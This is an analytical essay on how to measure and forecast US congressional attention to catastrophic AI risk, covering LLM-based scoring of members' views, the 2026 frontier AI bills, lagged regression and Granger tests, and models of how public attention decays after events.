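Counts of formal acts provide little information about members who have views on AI but have not sponsored a bill. In January 2026, one researcher tried to cover all of Congress by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI), how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China.

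Claude found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members, about 28% of Congress. Around 20 members, or 4%, seemed to take AGI seriously, with no obvious split between the parties. The members who worried most about existential risk were mainly Democrats, but the scores were noisy.

Members of Congress can take AGI seriously without worrying about catastrophic AI risk. The author named 21 members and described seven as not concerned, or not necessarily concerned, with safety. Most of the seven worried about losing a race to China. Some of the evidence was also thin. Representative Dan Crenshaw made the list because of a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The author quoted Representative Eric Burlison saying only that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which many people who doubt AGI would accept.

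The author warned that summaries of beliefs are "inherently subjective and noisy", that politicians often change their minds, and that AI had written much of the code. They checked many of the quotations and found few errors, and also checked a sample of the scores, which they considered reasonable.

Those checks cannot show what Claude missed. Some of the 151 members may have discussed AI only in a local radio interview or a long hearing transcript. Researchers could search by hand for statements from 30 randomly chosen members of that group. If they found none from any of the 30, they could reasonably conclude that Claude had missed statements from at most about 10% of the group.

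The scores may also depend on the model and the instructions. *Large Language Models* (2024) had four models label the same 10,000 randomly chosen congressional bills and varied the prompts. Repeating the scoring of Congress with several models and varied prompts, and comparing the results with scores from people who did not know the members' names or parties, would show how reliable the scores are.

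Even perfectly accurate scores would measure members' concern better than their attention. A member could get a high score for one alarming sentence and not mention AI risk again that year. To measure attention, researchers could collect every press release and floor speech each quarter, calculate the share that discussed AI risk, and compare the resulting series with the other indicators.

### The federal proposals of 2026

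Congress produced far more detailed proposals on catastrophic AI risk in 2026, but their number depends on how one counts. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft to get feedback before formally introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In July, they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which they had drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Trahan published a summary of an updated version in November, with the full text to follow. An analyst counting announcements would record at least three events, but they were all part of one legislative effort.

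By 4 December, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Stage | Lead sponsors | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version of the July bill | Trahan (Democrat) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Newly introduced | Schiff (Democrat) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
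| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. This was a large change from the July version of FRONTIER, which would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A count of bills would not capture that change.

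Hashim and colleagues see the proposals as a big step beyond vague statements that Congress should do something about AI. That seems right, because detailed text commits its sponsors to choices that opponents can attack. It is also good evidence that some members were paying close attention. But none of the three proposals had become law, so the count of enacted federal rules on frontier AI was still zero. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until 18 months later, around the middle of 2028.

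Legislators can announce a bill before releasing its full text. Senator Bernie Sanders did this with a bill to ban superintelligence, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports. An analyst should record the dates of the announcement and the formal introduction separately. Otherwise, an indicator could seem to predict a bill that its sponsor had already announced.

The sponsors are also a rough check on the January scores. Ten members led the three major proposals, the Sanders bill and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July. Four of the ten (Beyer, Lieu, Moran and Sanders) were among the 21 members who seemed to take AGI seriously. Ten members of Congress picked at random would include an average of 0.4 from that list. The scores identified likely sponsors much better than chance, but they missed six of the ten, including Schiff,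 who wrote in September that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years.

Any of these bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The number of new AI bills may therefore jump that month even if no member has become more interested in AI. Matching reintroduced bills to their earlier versions would keep analysts from mistaking the jump for a response to public pressure.

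## Testing which measures predict legislative attention

After choosing which legislative act to count, a researcher can test whether any indicator changes before that count does. Suppose the researcher measures hearings that discuss AI risk as a share of all hearings each month. The test must show that news coverage improves a forecast already based on the share in earlier months. It is not enough that the share tends to be high after heavy coverage, because hearings also tend to follow earlier hearings. A committee that starts looking into AI often holds several.

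### The lagged model

The usual tool is a regression with lags, which are past values of each series:

$$A_t=\alpha+\sum_{p=1}^{P}\phi_p A_{t-p}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\beta_{k,p}X_{k,t-p}+\gamma E_t+\varepsilon_t$$

- $A_t$ is legislative attention in month *t*, here AI risk's share of all hearings.
- $A_{t-p}$ is the same share *p* months earlier, and $\phi_p$ is how strongly it carries over into month *t*.
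- $X_{k,t-p}$ is the value of indicator *k*, such as AI risk's share of news stories, *p* months earlier.
- $\beta_{k,p}$ is how much the forecast changes when that earlier value is one unit higher.
- $P$ is the number of lags, and $K$ is the number of indicators.
- $E_t$ is a control for events. It could equal 1 in months with a serious AI accident and 0 in all others, and $\gamma$ is the difference such an event makes. Each extra control needs its own $\gamma$.
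- $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the equation cannot explain.

The Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, checks whether an indicator's past values improve the forecast. The analyst fits the equation with and without that indicator's lags and compares the errors:

$$F=\frac{(R_0-R_1)/m}{R_1/(n-c)}$$

Here $R_0$ is the sum of squared errors without the indicator, $R_1$ is the sum with it, $m$ is the number of lags added, $n$ is the number of months and $c$ is the number of coefficients in the larger equation. Adding even random numbers would reduce the errors a little, so the reduction has to be large relative to the number of lags added. In an invented example with 46 months and 6 coefficients, adding two lags of news coverage cuts the sum of squared errors from 100 to 85. Then $F=(15/2)/(85/40)\approx 3.5$, which is above the 5% significance threshold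 of about 3.2, so news coverage passes the test.

As with searches and surveys, a shared upward trend can make unrelated series seem connected, and most AI series have risen since ChatGPT's release. Comparing month-to-month changes instead of levels usually fixes this.

A vector autoregression (VAR) has one equation like this for each series, so the analyst can test both directions at once. Past news and past hearings predict this month's hearings, and they also predict this month's news. The equations also show how a sudden change in one series would affect the others over time, which researchers call an impulse response. Suppose the estimates for hearings ($A$) and news ($N$), both in percentage points above normal, are

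$$A_t=0.5A_{t-1}+0.2N_{t-1},\qquad N_t=0.6N_{t-1}+0.1A_{t-1}$$

If news coverage jumps by 10 points in one month, AI's share of hearings is 2 points above normal one month later, 2.2 points after two months and 1.9 points after three. The share peaks in the second month because the hearings prompted by news coverage lead to more hearings while coverage is still high.

### Why prediction does not show causation

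A measure can predict legislative attention without causing it. In politics, this most commonly happens because an event affects both with different delays. If an AI system shut down a hospital, reporters would cover it the same day, while a committee might need six weeks to arrange a hearing. News coverage would then predict the hearing even if the committee had acted because the hospital called its chair. Controlling for events helps only with those the researcher thought to include.

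Bevan, Jennings and Pickup compared the agendas of British select committees and American congressional hearings with measures of problems, such as GDP and crime rates, and with answers to the "most important problem" (MIP) question. They found evidence that committees in both countries responded directly to problems on most issues, which means committees could react before the public did or at the same time.

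An upcoming hearing can also raise the measures that are supposed to predict it. Committees announce hearings in advance, so journalists write previews and campaigns ask their supporters to send messages beforehand. As with bills, dating each hearing from its announcement reduces the problem.

An indicator can also matter even if it fails the test. A senator who expects voters to be angry about AI layoffs may call for a hearing before the anger appears in any survey. Monthly data don't show the order of events within a month.

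### Public priorities and congressional hearings

*Representation and agenda-setting* (Baumgartner and Jones, 2004) compared the public's priorities with those of Congress. According to *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019), it found that changes in answers to the "most important problem" (MIP) survey question correlated highly with changes in the share of hearings on issues such as the economy, health, the environment and foreign trade. The correlation was weaker for laws.

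This is good evidence that Congress and the public pay attention to the same things, but not that the public's attention shifts first. Barberá and colleagues point out that attention can spread from one group to another between two monthly surveys. The surveys would then show that both agendas had changed, but not which changed first.

The MIP evidence also comes mainly from big issues. *From Public to Publics* (Cavari and Freedman, 2019) sorted American answers from 1947 to 2015 into standard policy topics. Seven categories made up more than 90% of the public agenda, led by the economy at 36% and defence and international affairs at 25%. Technology shared the rest with about a dozen other topics. A question that predicts legislative attention to wars and recessions may therefore have no predictive value for an issue that makes up 1% of the public agenda.

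### Who moves first on social media

Barberá and colleagues used daily data to test whether members of Congress or the public took up issues first. They collected about 650,000 Twitter posts by members of Congress from 2013 and 2014, and posts from four samples of American users. The samples were about 25,000 randomly chosen people, 10,000 people who followed at least one of five major news outlets, and 10,000 supporters of each party. Supporters were people who followed at least three of the party's members of Congress and none from the other party. Software sorted the posts by topic, and the researchers kept 46 political issues, such as gun violence and student debt, none of which was AI.

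They then fitted a VAR with seven daily lags, and included posts by 36 large media outlets to account for the news. Because shares cannot fall below zero, they converted each group's share of attention $Y$ into log odds, $\ln\frac{Y}{1-Y}$. (This conversion fails when a share is exactly zero, which would be common in a monthly series of AI hearings.)

The table shows how much extra attention members of Congress would pay to an issue after each group's attention to it rose by 10 percentage points for one day. The figures are totals over 15 days, so 3 points is an average of 0.2 points a day.

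| Group whose attention rose | Response of Democrats in Congress | Response of Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| The members' own party supporters | about 3 | about 3 |
| The other party's supporters | 2.5 | 2 |
| People who follow the news | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Random sample | 2 | 1.5 |

Legislators also influenced the public's attention, but less strongly than the public influenced theirs. When attention rose by 10 points among Republicans in Congress, their supporters' attention rose by 1.25 points. Barberá and colleagues conclude that legislators are more likely to follow the public than to lead it, and that they mostly follow their own supporters.

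The gap between supporters and the random sample looks modest in the table, but ordinary users posted so little about politics that a 10-point rise in their attention to one issue would be very unusual. Large shifts were more common among members of Congress because they posted much more about politics. Members could therefore lead the public more often in practice than the responses to equal 10-point changes suggest.

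The study is good evidence about the order in which people posted, but it can't rule out a common cause. A party organisation or campaign group could send the same message to supporters and legislators, and supporters might post it sooner. Posting is also one of the easiest things a legislator can do. Party supporters may matter less for AI, because worry about AI does not divide the parties as sharply as health care or guns did in 2013.

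Changes in news outlets' attention also predicted changes in Congress's attention better than the reverse. The outlets' attention followed that of party supporters more than that of legislators.

### News coverage and parliamentary questions

The broadest evidence on news comes from Europe. Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues (2016), in *Do the media set the parliamentary agenda?*, studied Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, mostly from the mid-1990s to the 2000s. They sorted 97,634 parliamentary questions and about 246,000 news items into around 20 topics, then calculated each topic's share of questions and news in each month. Their equation for questions was

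$$Q_t=0.013+0.273\,Q_{t-1}+0.275\,Q_{t-12}+0.126\,N_{t-1}$$

where $Q$ is a topic's share of questions and $N$ is its share of news. The 12-month lag accounts for seasonal patterns such as annual budget debates. A rise of 1 percentage point in a topic's news coverage predicted a rise of 0.126 points in its share of questions the next month. In the other direction, a 1-point rise in questions predicted a rise of only 0.029 points in news coverage.

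Technology, grouped with science, space and communications, made up about 3% of the news and 2% of the questions. If its news share rose from 3% to 8%, the equation predicts its share of questions would rise by about 0.6 points the next month, to 2.6%. If coverage stayed at 8%, the lags of $Q$ would add to the effect, and the total would approach $0.126/(1-0.273-0.275)\approx 0.28$ points for each extra point of news. These estimates assume technology behaves like the average topic.

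Opposition parties reacted twice as strongly as governing parties (0.134 points compared with 0.067). News tends to report failures, which are more useful to politicians who want to criticise the government. But in separate tests for each country, the difference between opposition and governing parties was significant only in Belgium and Spain. News coverage predicted questions in every country except France.

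Vliegenthart and colleagues warn that the pattern might reverse for bills and laws, with the media following politicians. Congress has no regular question time, and the closest American equivalents to parliamentary questions are probably speeches, letters and social media posts, so the result is weak evidence about hearings.

### When news influence holds

Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, reviewed 19 earlier studies. Eight found that news strongly influenced politicians' agendas, four found considerable influence, three weak influence and four hardly any. *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda* counts more than 30 further studies between 2005 and 2015.

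Much of the disagreement between studies comes from measuring different outcomes. Every study in the review that found a strong influence measured symbolic acts, such as speeches, which need not change policy. Studies of laws and spending found much less influence. This makes sense because a politician can respond to a headline the same day, while changing a budget requires negotiations and votes, which take time. An analyst should therefore use lags of days or weeks for speeches and months for bills.

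Some of the contrary results are about laws. Jack Walker found in 1977 that *The New York Times*'s coverage of three safety laws followed the Senate's work on them rather than leading it. John Kingdon interviewed policymakers in Washington for a 1984 book and found few examples of the media independently affecting the government's agenda. He noted that dramatic stories often appear near the end of the policymaking process.

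Election campaigns also change how news and politicians influence each other. In a day-by-day study of the 1997 British campaign, parties influenced the news but hardly responded to it. In the 1990 race for governor of Texas, candidates' television adverts influenced television news, but the news had no effect on the adverts. During a campaign, politicians constantly supply journalists with events and statements. A model of AI news and Congress should treat the autumn of 2026 separately, because candidates' adverts about data centres could have caused much of the coverage.

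Walgrave and Van Aelst also suggest that news matters more when an issue is new, when people can't observe it directly, when one institution is clearly responsible, and when the coverage points to an obvious solution. Catastrophic AI risk meets the first two conditions fairly well. But many agencies and committees share responsibility for it, and experts disagree about solutions. These conditions are hypotheses, partly borrowed from research on the public, so they are a weak basis for predicting how Congress will react.

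### Concern and searches in state climate policy

Bromley-Trujillo and Poe provide the best model for comparing two of the indicators. They counted how many of nine climate policies each American state adopted each year from 2004 to 2010. States adopted an average of 0.53 policies a year, and the most any state adopted in one year was 5.

The researchers measured concern as the share of each state's residents who considered climate change a problem. National polls have too few respondents in small states, so the researchers estimated opinion for different demographic groups and weighted the groups to match each state's population. They measured attention with Google searches for "global warming", "climate change", "acid rain" and "pollution". The model also accounted for internet access, ideology, party control, policies already adopted and policies in neighbouring states.

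Both indicators predicted adoption, but searches predicted it more strongly. Going from the state that searched least (Delaware) to the one that searched most (New York) was associated with about 1.5 more policies a year, while going from the least to the most concerned state was associated with less than half a policy more. Going from the lowest to the highest level of membership in the Sierra Club, an environmental group, was associated with almost two more policies. Republican control of a legislature reduced adoption.

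To check whether new laws were causing the searches, the researchers repeated the analysis with the previous year's searches. The difference between the states with the fewest and most searches fell from 1.5 policies to about 1. The researchers consider this evidence that attention comes before legislation, but about 70% of the variation in searches was between states rather than over time. People in New York searched a lot in most years, so one year's searches there were bound to resemble the next year's. The study is therefore weaker evidence that a rise in searches predicts a new law than that states with more searches adopt more climate policies.

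Utah illustrates the remaining problem. Wildfires burned about 76,000 acres there in 2004 and 629,000 in 2007. Searches rose similarly, and the state began to adopt climate policies. But the fires may have persuaded legislators directly, in which case the state would have adopted the policies even if nobody had searched.

Bromley-Trujillo and Poe note that people who pay attention to climate change mostly want action on it. Attention to AI does not imply support for one kind of policy, so a similar study of AI would need to measure searches about specific harms and count laws that restrict AI separately from laws that protect it.

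Searches and news coverage are also hard to separate. *How to measure public demand for policies* (Oehl, Schaffer and Bernauer, 2017) describes Joseph Ripberger's Granger tests on searches and *New York Times* coverage. Searches predicted coverage, but coverage also predicted searches for two of the three issues. If a model of congressional attention includes both, the estimate for each can include some of the other's effect.

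### The case that legislators and interest groups lead

Some researchers think politicians mostly lead the public. Most people know little about legislation and take cues from politicians they trust, so a politician who wants a policy has a reason to create public demand for it. According to Barberá and colleagues, government officials repeatedly told the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro that they tracked public opinion to "educate, lead, or otherwise influence public attitudes".

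Interest groups could influence both legislators and the public. Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016) argue that organised interests shape which problems members of Congress discuss because members depend on them for support. A group can matter in this way without ever changing a vote. Spending cuts become more likely if Congress treats the deficit as the country's main economic problem, whereas Congress will spend its time on welfare and education if it treats poverty as the main problem. AI companies could similarly benefit if members discussed competition with China instead of losing control of AI, even if the companies didn't lobby against any particular bill.

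Barberá and colleagues found that members of Congress followed their supporters more than supporters followed them, which is evidence against a strong version of the view that legislators lead. It is weaker evidence against the influence of interest groups, because the model did not include them. Lobbying reports could fill part of that gap, but federal law requires them only every quarter, so four years would give 16 observations. The analyst would also need to test whether congressional attention increases lobbying, because companies hire lobbyists when Congress starts working on a subject that affects them.

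### Ranking the indicators

The indicators with the best evidence mostly predict the cheapest acts. This table ranks them from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Indicator | Evidence that it predicts attention | Typical lead | Legislative act |
|---|---|---|---|
| News coverage | Strong for symbolic acts, mixed for laws | About a month or less | Parliamentary questions, speeches |
| Party supporters' posts | Fairly strong, but from one Congress | Days to two weeks | Legislators' posts |
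| MIP answers | Strong match with hearings, little evidence of who moves first | Unknown | Hearings, and laws to a lesser extent |
| Searches | Limited to one issue, and mostly differences between states | Perhaps up to a year | State laws |
| Concern | Weaker than searches in the same study | Unknown | State laws |
| Messages to legislators | Experiments tested votes, not attention | Unknown | Votes on existing bills |
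| Purchases, donations, boycotts and local votes | No test in these studies | Unknown | None established |

Messages to legislators would rank first if the outcome were a floor vote, because experiments in New Hampshire and Michigan randomly assigned them. They rank low here because the bills in those experiments were already on the agenda, so the results don't show whether messages draw legislators' attention to an issue. The last row also ranks low for lack of evidence. A local vote to recall a mayor over a data centre could be an excellent predictor of what nearby legislators do next, but this is untested.

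The order could easily be different for AI, which none of these studies covered. News has the most evidence partly because researchers have studied it most.

### What 48 months of AI data can show

There were 48 months from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to November 2026. Suppose a researcher uses four indicators with six monthly lags each to predict AI's share of hearings. That requires 24 coefficients. Six lags of that share and a constant bring the total to 31, before any event controls. If all the series start in December 2022, the first six months lack a complete set of lags, which leaves 42 usable months, only 11 more than the number of coefficients.

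With so few spare observations, the model would appear to fit well even if the indicators were random numbers. On average, 24 useless coefficients would explain about $24/35\approx 69\%$ of the variation that past hearings did not explain. To pass a joint test at the 5% level, the four indicators would have to explain about 85% of it. A full VAR with all five series would have 155 coefficients.

A model with one indicator, one lag and two event controls is much more reasonable, since it estimates five coefficients from 47 usable months. But it would have an 80% chance of detecting the indicator only if that indicator explained about a sixth of the remaining variation. In the European study, news explained at most about 2%. Detecting an effect that small in a single series would take nearly 400 months, or about 33 years. The effect could be larger for AI, but failing to find one in 48 months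 would be very weak evidence that news doesn't matter.

The outcome may also be too rare for this test. If Congress held five hearings a year that discussed catastrophic AI risk, at least seven months of the year would have none. Gallup's technology category has the same limitation because it has hardly moved.

Weekly counts of floor speeches and press releases would give about 200 observations. This would make it easier to test for quick reactions, although neighbouring weeks often reflect the same news story and so aren't fully independent. Whichever outcome the researcher uses, they could fit the model on data up to the end of 2025 and check whether adding the indicator improves its forecasts for 2026. This check matters because an indicator that only improves the fit to past data is of little use as a warning.

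The AI studies closest to such a test used outcomes other than legislative attention. Rafe and Das related searches to patents, and Shen related newspaper coverage to stock prices. A published test that does use legislative attention may still exist, so a researcher should search for one before starting.

### Designs with more information

Comparing states provides more data and, with 150 new state AI laws in 2025, a less rare outcome. A suitable model is

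$$L_{s,t}=\alpha_s+\tau_t+\beta_1 C_{s,t-1}+\beta_2 G_{s,t-1}+\varepsilon_{s,t}$$

where $L_{s,t}$ is the number of AI risk laws that state *s* passes in year *t*, $C$ is concern about AI risk in the previous year and $G$ is the state's search attention in the previous year. The constant $\alpha_s$ accounts for lasting differences between states, such as California's large technology industry. The term $\tau_t$ accounts for anything that affects all states in the same year, such as a new model from OpenAI. The remaining comparison is whether a state passes more laws than usual after its own concern or searches rise by more than they do elsewhere.

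Fifty states over four years give 200 observations. A model with the two indicators, 50 state constants and terms for three of the years has 55 coefficients, which leaves 145 degrees of freedom. However, four state legislatures, including Texas's, normally meet only every other year, so the analysis should include only years with a regular session. States also copy each other's bills, so it should control for laws in neighbouring states. Reliable state estimates of concern would require large surveys that ask the same AI question every year.

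Researchers can also use local events that happen at different times, such as proposals to build data centres. They can compare members of Congress whose districts have just received a proposal with members whose districts have not received one yet. In an invented example, AI's share of members' press releases rises from 2% to 6% in districts with a new proposal and from 2% to 3% in the others. The estimated effect of a proposal is 3 percentage points, because the change in the other districts indicates that a 1-point rise would probably have happened anyway.

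This comparison works only if attention in both groups of districts would have changed by the same amount without the proposals. Companies may avoid places where politicians already criticise AI, so researchers should check that attention in the two groups followed similar trends before the proposals. They should also avoid using districts with earlier proposals as the comparison, since attention there may still be changing.

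A data-centre proposal is also the wrong event for studying catastrophic AI risk, which rarely has a local cause. Researchers could instead repeat the experiment by King, Schneer and White, in which small news outlets published stories in randomly chosen weeks. Local outlets would run stories about loss of control over AI, and the researchers would compare how often the area's members of Congress mentioned the subject in weeks with and without stories.

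## Estimating how quickly attention decays

Legislators may give speeches only days or weeks after news coverage, but a bill can take many months to pass. A surge of attention to AI risk is therefore more likely to help a bill if the attention lasts. *Up and Down with Ecology*, by the economist Anthony Downs (1972), is the best-known account of how attention fades. It argues that Americans rarely focus on a domestic problem for long, even if it remains largely unsolved, and that attention usually passes through five stages.

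1. Pre-problem: Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but most of the public has not noticed.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: Dramatic events make people notice the problem, and they expect to solve it quickly.
3. Realising the cost: People learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the cause. Cars create smog, for example, but millions of people want to drive.
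4. Gradual decline: People become discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer issue usually attracts their attention.
5. Post-problem: Attention stays low and occasionally revives, but its average level is higher than before the discovery.

Downs thought that issues generally go through this cycle if they meet three conditions to some degree: most people don't suffer from the problem themselves, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it isn't exciting enough to hold people's interest. AI's current harms seem to meet the first two. Catastrophic AI risk meets the first in an unusual way, since nobody has suffered the harm yet. As for the third, extinction is a dramatic subject, but months can pass without anything new for television to show. Inflation fails the first condition because nearly everyone pays higher prices, which helps explain why economic problems keep returning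 to the top of Gallup's list.

### Whether government activity outlasts attention

Downs based the cycle on his own observations. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the cycle using 2,071 cases in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. The paper compared these changes with answers to the "most important problem" (MIP) question in 79 Gallup polls.

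In seven of 12 policy areas, organisational change and public attention peaked in the same decade. In four others, organisational change peaked the decade after public attention did, and in social welfare it peaked first. This is consistent with the government responding to the public, but a comparison by decade is far too coarse to show what happens after a surge of a few weeks.

Peters and Hogwood also found that organisational activity in five policy areas was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, which is consistent with Downs's fifth stage. That figure probably overstates the difference, because their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve, which gave later periods more time for changes. Dividing their counts by the number of years gives about 2.2 changes a year in transport before its peak decade and 1.8 after it. Housing, which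 was not among the five areas, fell from 2.3 to 1.5. The yearly rates in defence and welfare still at least roughly doubled, so activity was higher after the peak in some areas but not all.

### Calculating a half-life

To measure decay over days or weeks, the simplest model assumes that attention has a normal level, called the baseline, and that an event adds an excess that shrinks at a constant rate:

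$$A(t)=B+(P-B)e^{-\lambda t},\qquad h=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

Here $A(t)$ is attention at time *t* after the peak, $B$ is the baseline, $P$ is the peak and $\lambda$ is the rate of decay. The half-life $h$ is the time in which attention above its normal level falls by half. An analyst who knows the baseline and the peak needs only one later reading to estimate it:

$$h=\frac{t\,\ln 2}{\ln\frac{P-B}{A(t)-B}}$$

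Suppose searches about AI risk normally score 20, jump to 100 after an accident and stand at 40 two weeks later. The excess over the normal score has halved twice in two weeks, from 80 to 20, so its half-life is one week. Over the next two weeks the excess would halve twice more, to 5, and the score would be 25. Google's rescaling does not affect the half-life because it multiplies all the scores in a download by the same number.

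A wrong baseline does affect it. These are the results for the same readings of 100 and 40 with different baselines:

| Assumed baseline | Half-life | Predicted score after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6 days | 16 |
| 10 | 8.8 days | 20 |
| 20 | 7.0 days | 25 |
| 30 | 5.0 days | 31 |

An average of the eight to twelve weeks before the event is a reasonable baseline for a stable issue. But normal attention to AI may be rising, in which case an analyst who uses this average would mistake some of that growth for lingering interest in the event. If those weeks include the end of an earlier spike, the baseline will be too high and the estimated half-life too short. The best approach is to fit a trend to the earlier data, extend it past the event, and report the half-life for several plausible baselines.

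### Fast and slow decay

A single half-life often fits badly because attention tends to fall quickly at first and then slowly. In 2019, Cristian Candia and co-authors explained this pattern with two kinds of memory. Communicative memory ($u$) comes from people talking about something, while cultural memory ($v$) comes from records such as books and articles:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-(p+r)u,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=ru-qv$$

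Communicative memory fades at rate *p* and turns into cultural memory at rate *r*, and cultural memory fades at rate *q*. If attention starts at $N$ and there are no records yet, total attention is the sum of a fast and a slow exponential:

$$S(t)=\frac{N}{p+r-q}\left[(p-q)e^{-(p+r)t}+r\,e^{-qt}\right]$$

Candia and co-authors tested the model on citations of about 485,000 physics papers and 1.7 million American patents, and on the online popularity of songs, films and athletes' biographies. It generally fitted better than the single exponential and log-normal curves that earlier researchers had used. Communicative memory lasted about 5.6 years for songs but 20 to 30 years for biographies. We can't use these durations to predict how long people will discuss an AI accident, though the shape of the curve might be similar.

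Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, applied a related model to daily views of English Wikipedia articles. They studied 8,684 deaths of notable people and 237 earthquakes, aviation accidents, mass murders and terrorist attacks. In their model, the fast part shrinks exponentially and the slow part follows a power law:

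$$S(t)=C_1e^{-\beta t}+C_2t^{-\alpha}$$

The fast rate $\beta$ was about 0.4 a day in every category, which gives a half-life of roughly 1.7 days. The slow part typically became larger than the fast part after 10 or 11 days. The slow part has no fixed half-life. With $\alpha=0.3$, a typical value, it halves between day 10 and day 100, and would take until day 1,000 to halve again.

*Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) found a similar change in mentions of 2,362 public figures after their deaths. The temporary burst of mentions became smaller than the lasting level after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter.

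Ignoring the slow part can lead to a bad forecast. Suppose an AI accident adds 80 points of attention, of which 72 fade with a half-life of 2 days and 8 fade with a half-life of 60 days. About 7 points remain after two weeks. An analyst who fits a single exponential to those two weeks of data gets a half-life of about four days and predicts that almost nothing will remain after eight weeks. About 4 points will still remain, which the analyst might mistake for a permanent rise in the baseline.

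### Whether attention fades faster than it used to

Half-lives estimated from old data may be too long for current events. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) studied the most popular hashtags in about 43 billion Twitter posts. A hashtag stayed in the global top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016, a fall of about a third. The paper also found that attention came to rise and fall more steeply over the years in a century of books, four decades of film ticket sales, and shorter series of Google searches and Reddit comments. The peaks did not get consistently higher or lower.

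They explain the change with a model in which topics compete for limited attention. As people produce and consume more material, they lose interest in each topic sooner. The model reproduces the patterns well, but changes to the websites themselves could have contributed too.

Unlike Twitter hashtags, Wikipedia traffic and scientific citations showed almost no acceleration. A half-life measured from Twitter posts in 2013 is therefore probably too long for social media in 2026, but there is less reason to adjust a half-life based on Wikipedia views. Extending the Twitter trend for another ten years would be a mistake, because the time hashtags spend in the top 50 would then have fallen to zero by about 2023.

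### Attention after mass shootings

American mass shootings are useful for comparing measures because they are sudden and researchers have tracked many of them in news, searches and polls. The Trace (2018), a news site about gun violence, measured the share of articles in about 63,000 English-language publications that mentioned terms such as "gun control" after eight shootings. Axios' *The mass shooting news cycle is still short-lived* (2019) did a similar analysis of Google searches. Gallup (2018) tracked answers to its MIP question after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, on 14 February 2018.

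| Measure | Source | How attention faded | Approximate half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia views | Igarashi and colleagues | Fast phase after mass murders | 1.7 days |
| News | The Trace | From 2% of articles to near normal in two weeks | 4 days |
| Searches | Axios | Above 5 out of 100 for two or three weeks | 3 to 6 days |
| MIP answers | Gallup | From 13% to 3% in two months | 23 days |

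The news and search half-lives are rough estimates based on assumptions. For news, the assumption is that a tenth of the extra coverage was left after two weeks. For searches, it is that peaks were between 50 and 100 and the normal level was near zero. A *Washington Post* analysis quoted in Hot Air's *It takes about three weeks for Americans to stop paying attention* (2019) shows similar timing, with searches for "shooting" returning to their earlier level within about 20 days.

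The Gallup half-life uses a baseline of 1%, so the share of people naming guns fell from 12 points above the baseline to 2 points above it over 60 days. The half-life is also uncertain because few people named guns by May. With about 1,000 interviews and a design effect of 2, the true share in May could have been between 1.8% and 4.9%. Even if the March figure was exactly right, the half-life could have been between 15 and 37 days.

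Gallup's first interviews after the Parkland shooting began 16 days later, by which time Wikipedia views would normally have entered their slow phase. The MIP series may therefore have missed a faster initial fall. Monthly polls cannot measure a half-life of a few days, however large the sample.

The measured rate of decay also depends on the search term. KentWired's *You probably forgot about Sutherland Springs by now*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, reports that searches for "Newtown" fell by 75% within four days of their peak after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School there, which implies a half-life of two days. After Parkland, searches for "gun control" were still at 95 out of 100 eight days later, according to GantNews. People can stop searching for an event while still searching for ways to respond to it. For AI, an analyst should track the name of a company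 or incident separately from terms such as "AI regulation".

### When new events interrupt the decay

News coverage didn't decline smoothly after Parkland because surviving students organised a campaign. On 24 March, the day of their March for Our Lives, nearly 9% of articles in The Trace's data mentioned gun control or related terms, compared with 4% at the first peak. Yet the share of Americans naming guns as the top problem fell from 13% in early March to 6% in early April. More coverage may have slowed the fall, but it did not stop it. Gallup noted that support for stricter gun laws seemed to be lasting even as guns faded from MIP answers, so salience can fall without a change in policy preferences.

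Legislative debate may also have kept the public's attention on guns after Sandy Hook. Gallup reports that MIP mentions rose from 0% to 4% after the shooting, stayed near that level for the next few months while Congress debated gun laws, and reached 7% in April 2013 (4% in an earlier Gallup report). Mentions fell almost to zero after a key Senate vote failed that month. A half-life calculated from those months would be meaningless if the debate was helping to create the attention being measured.

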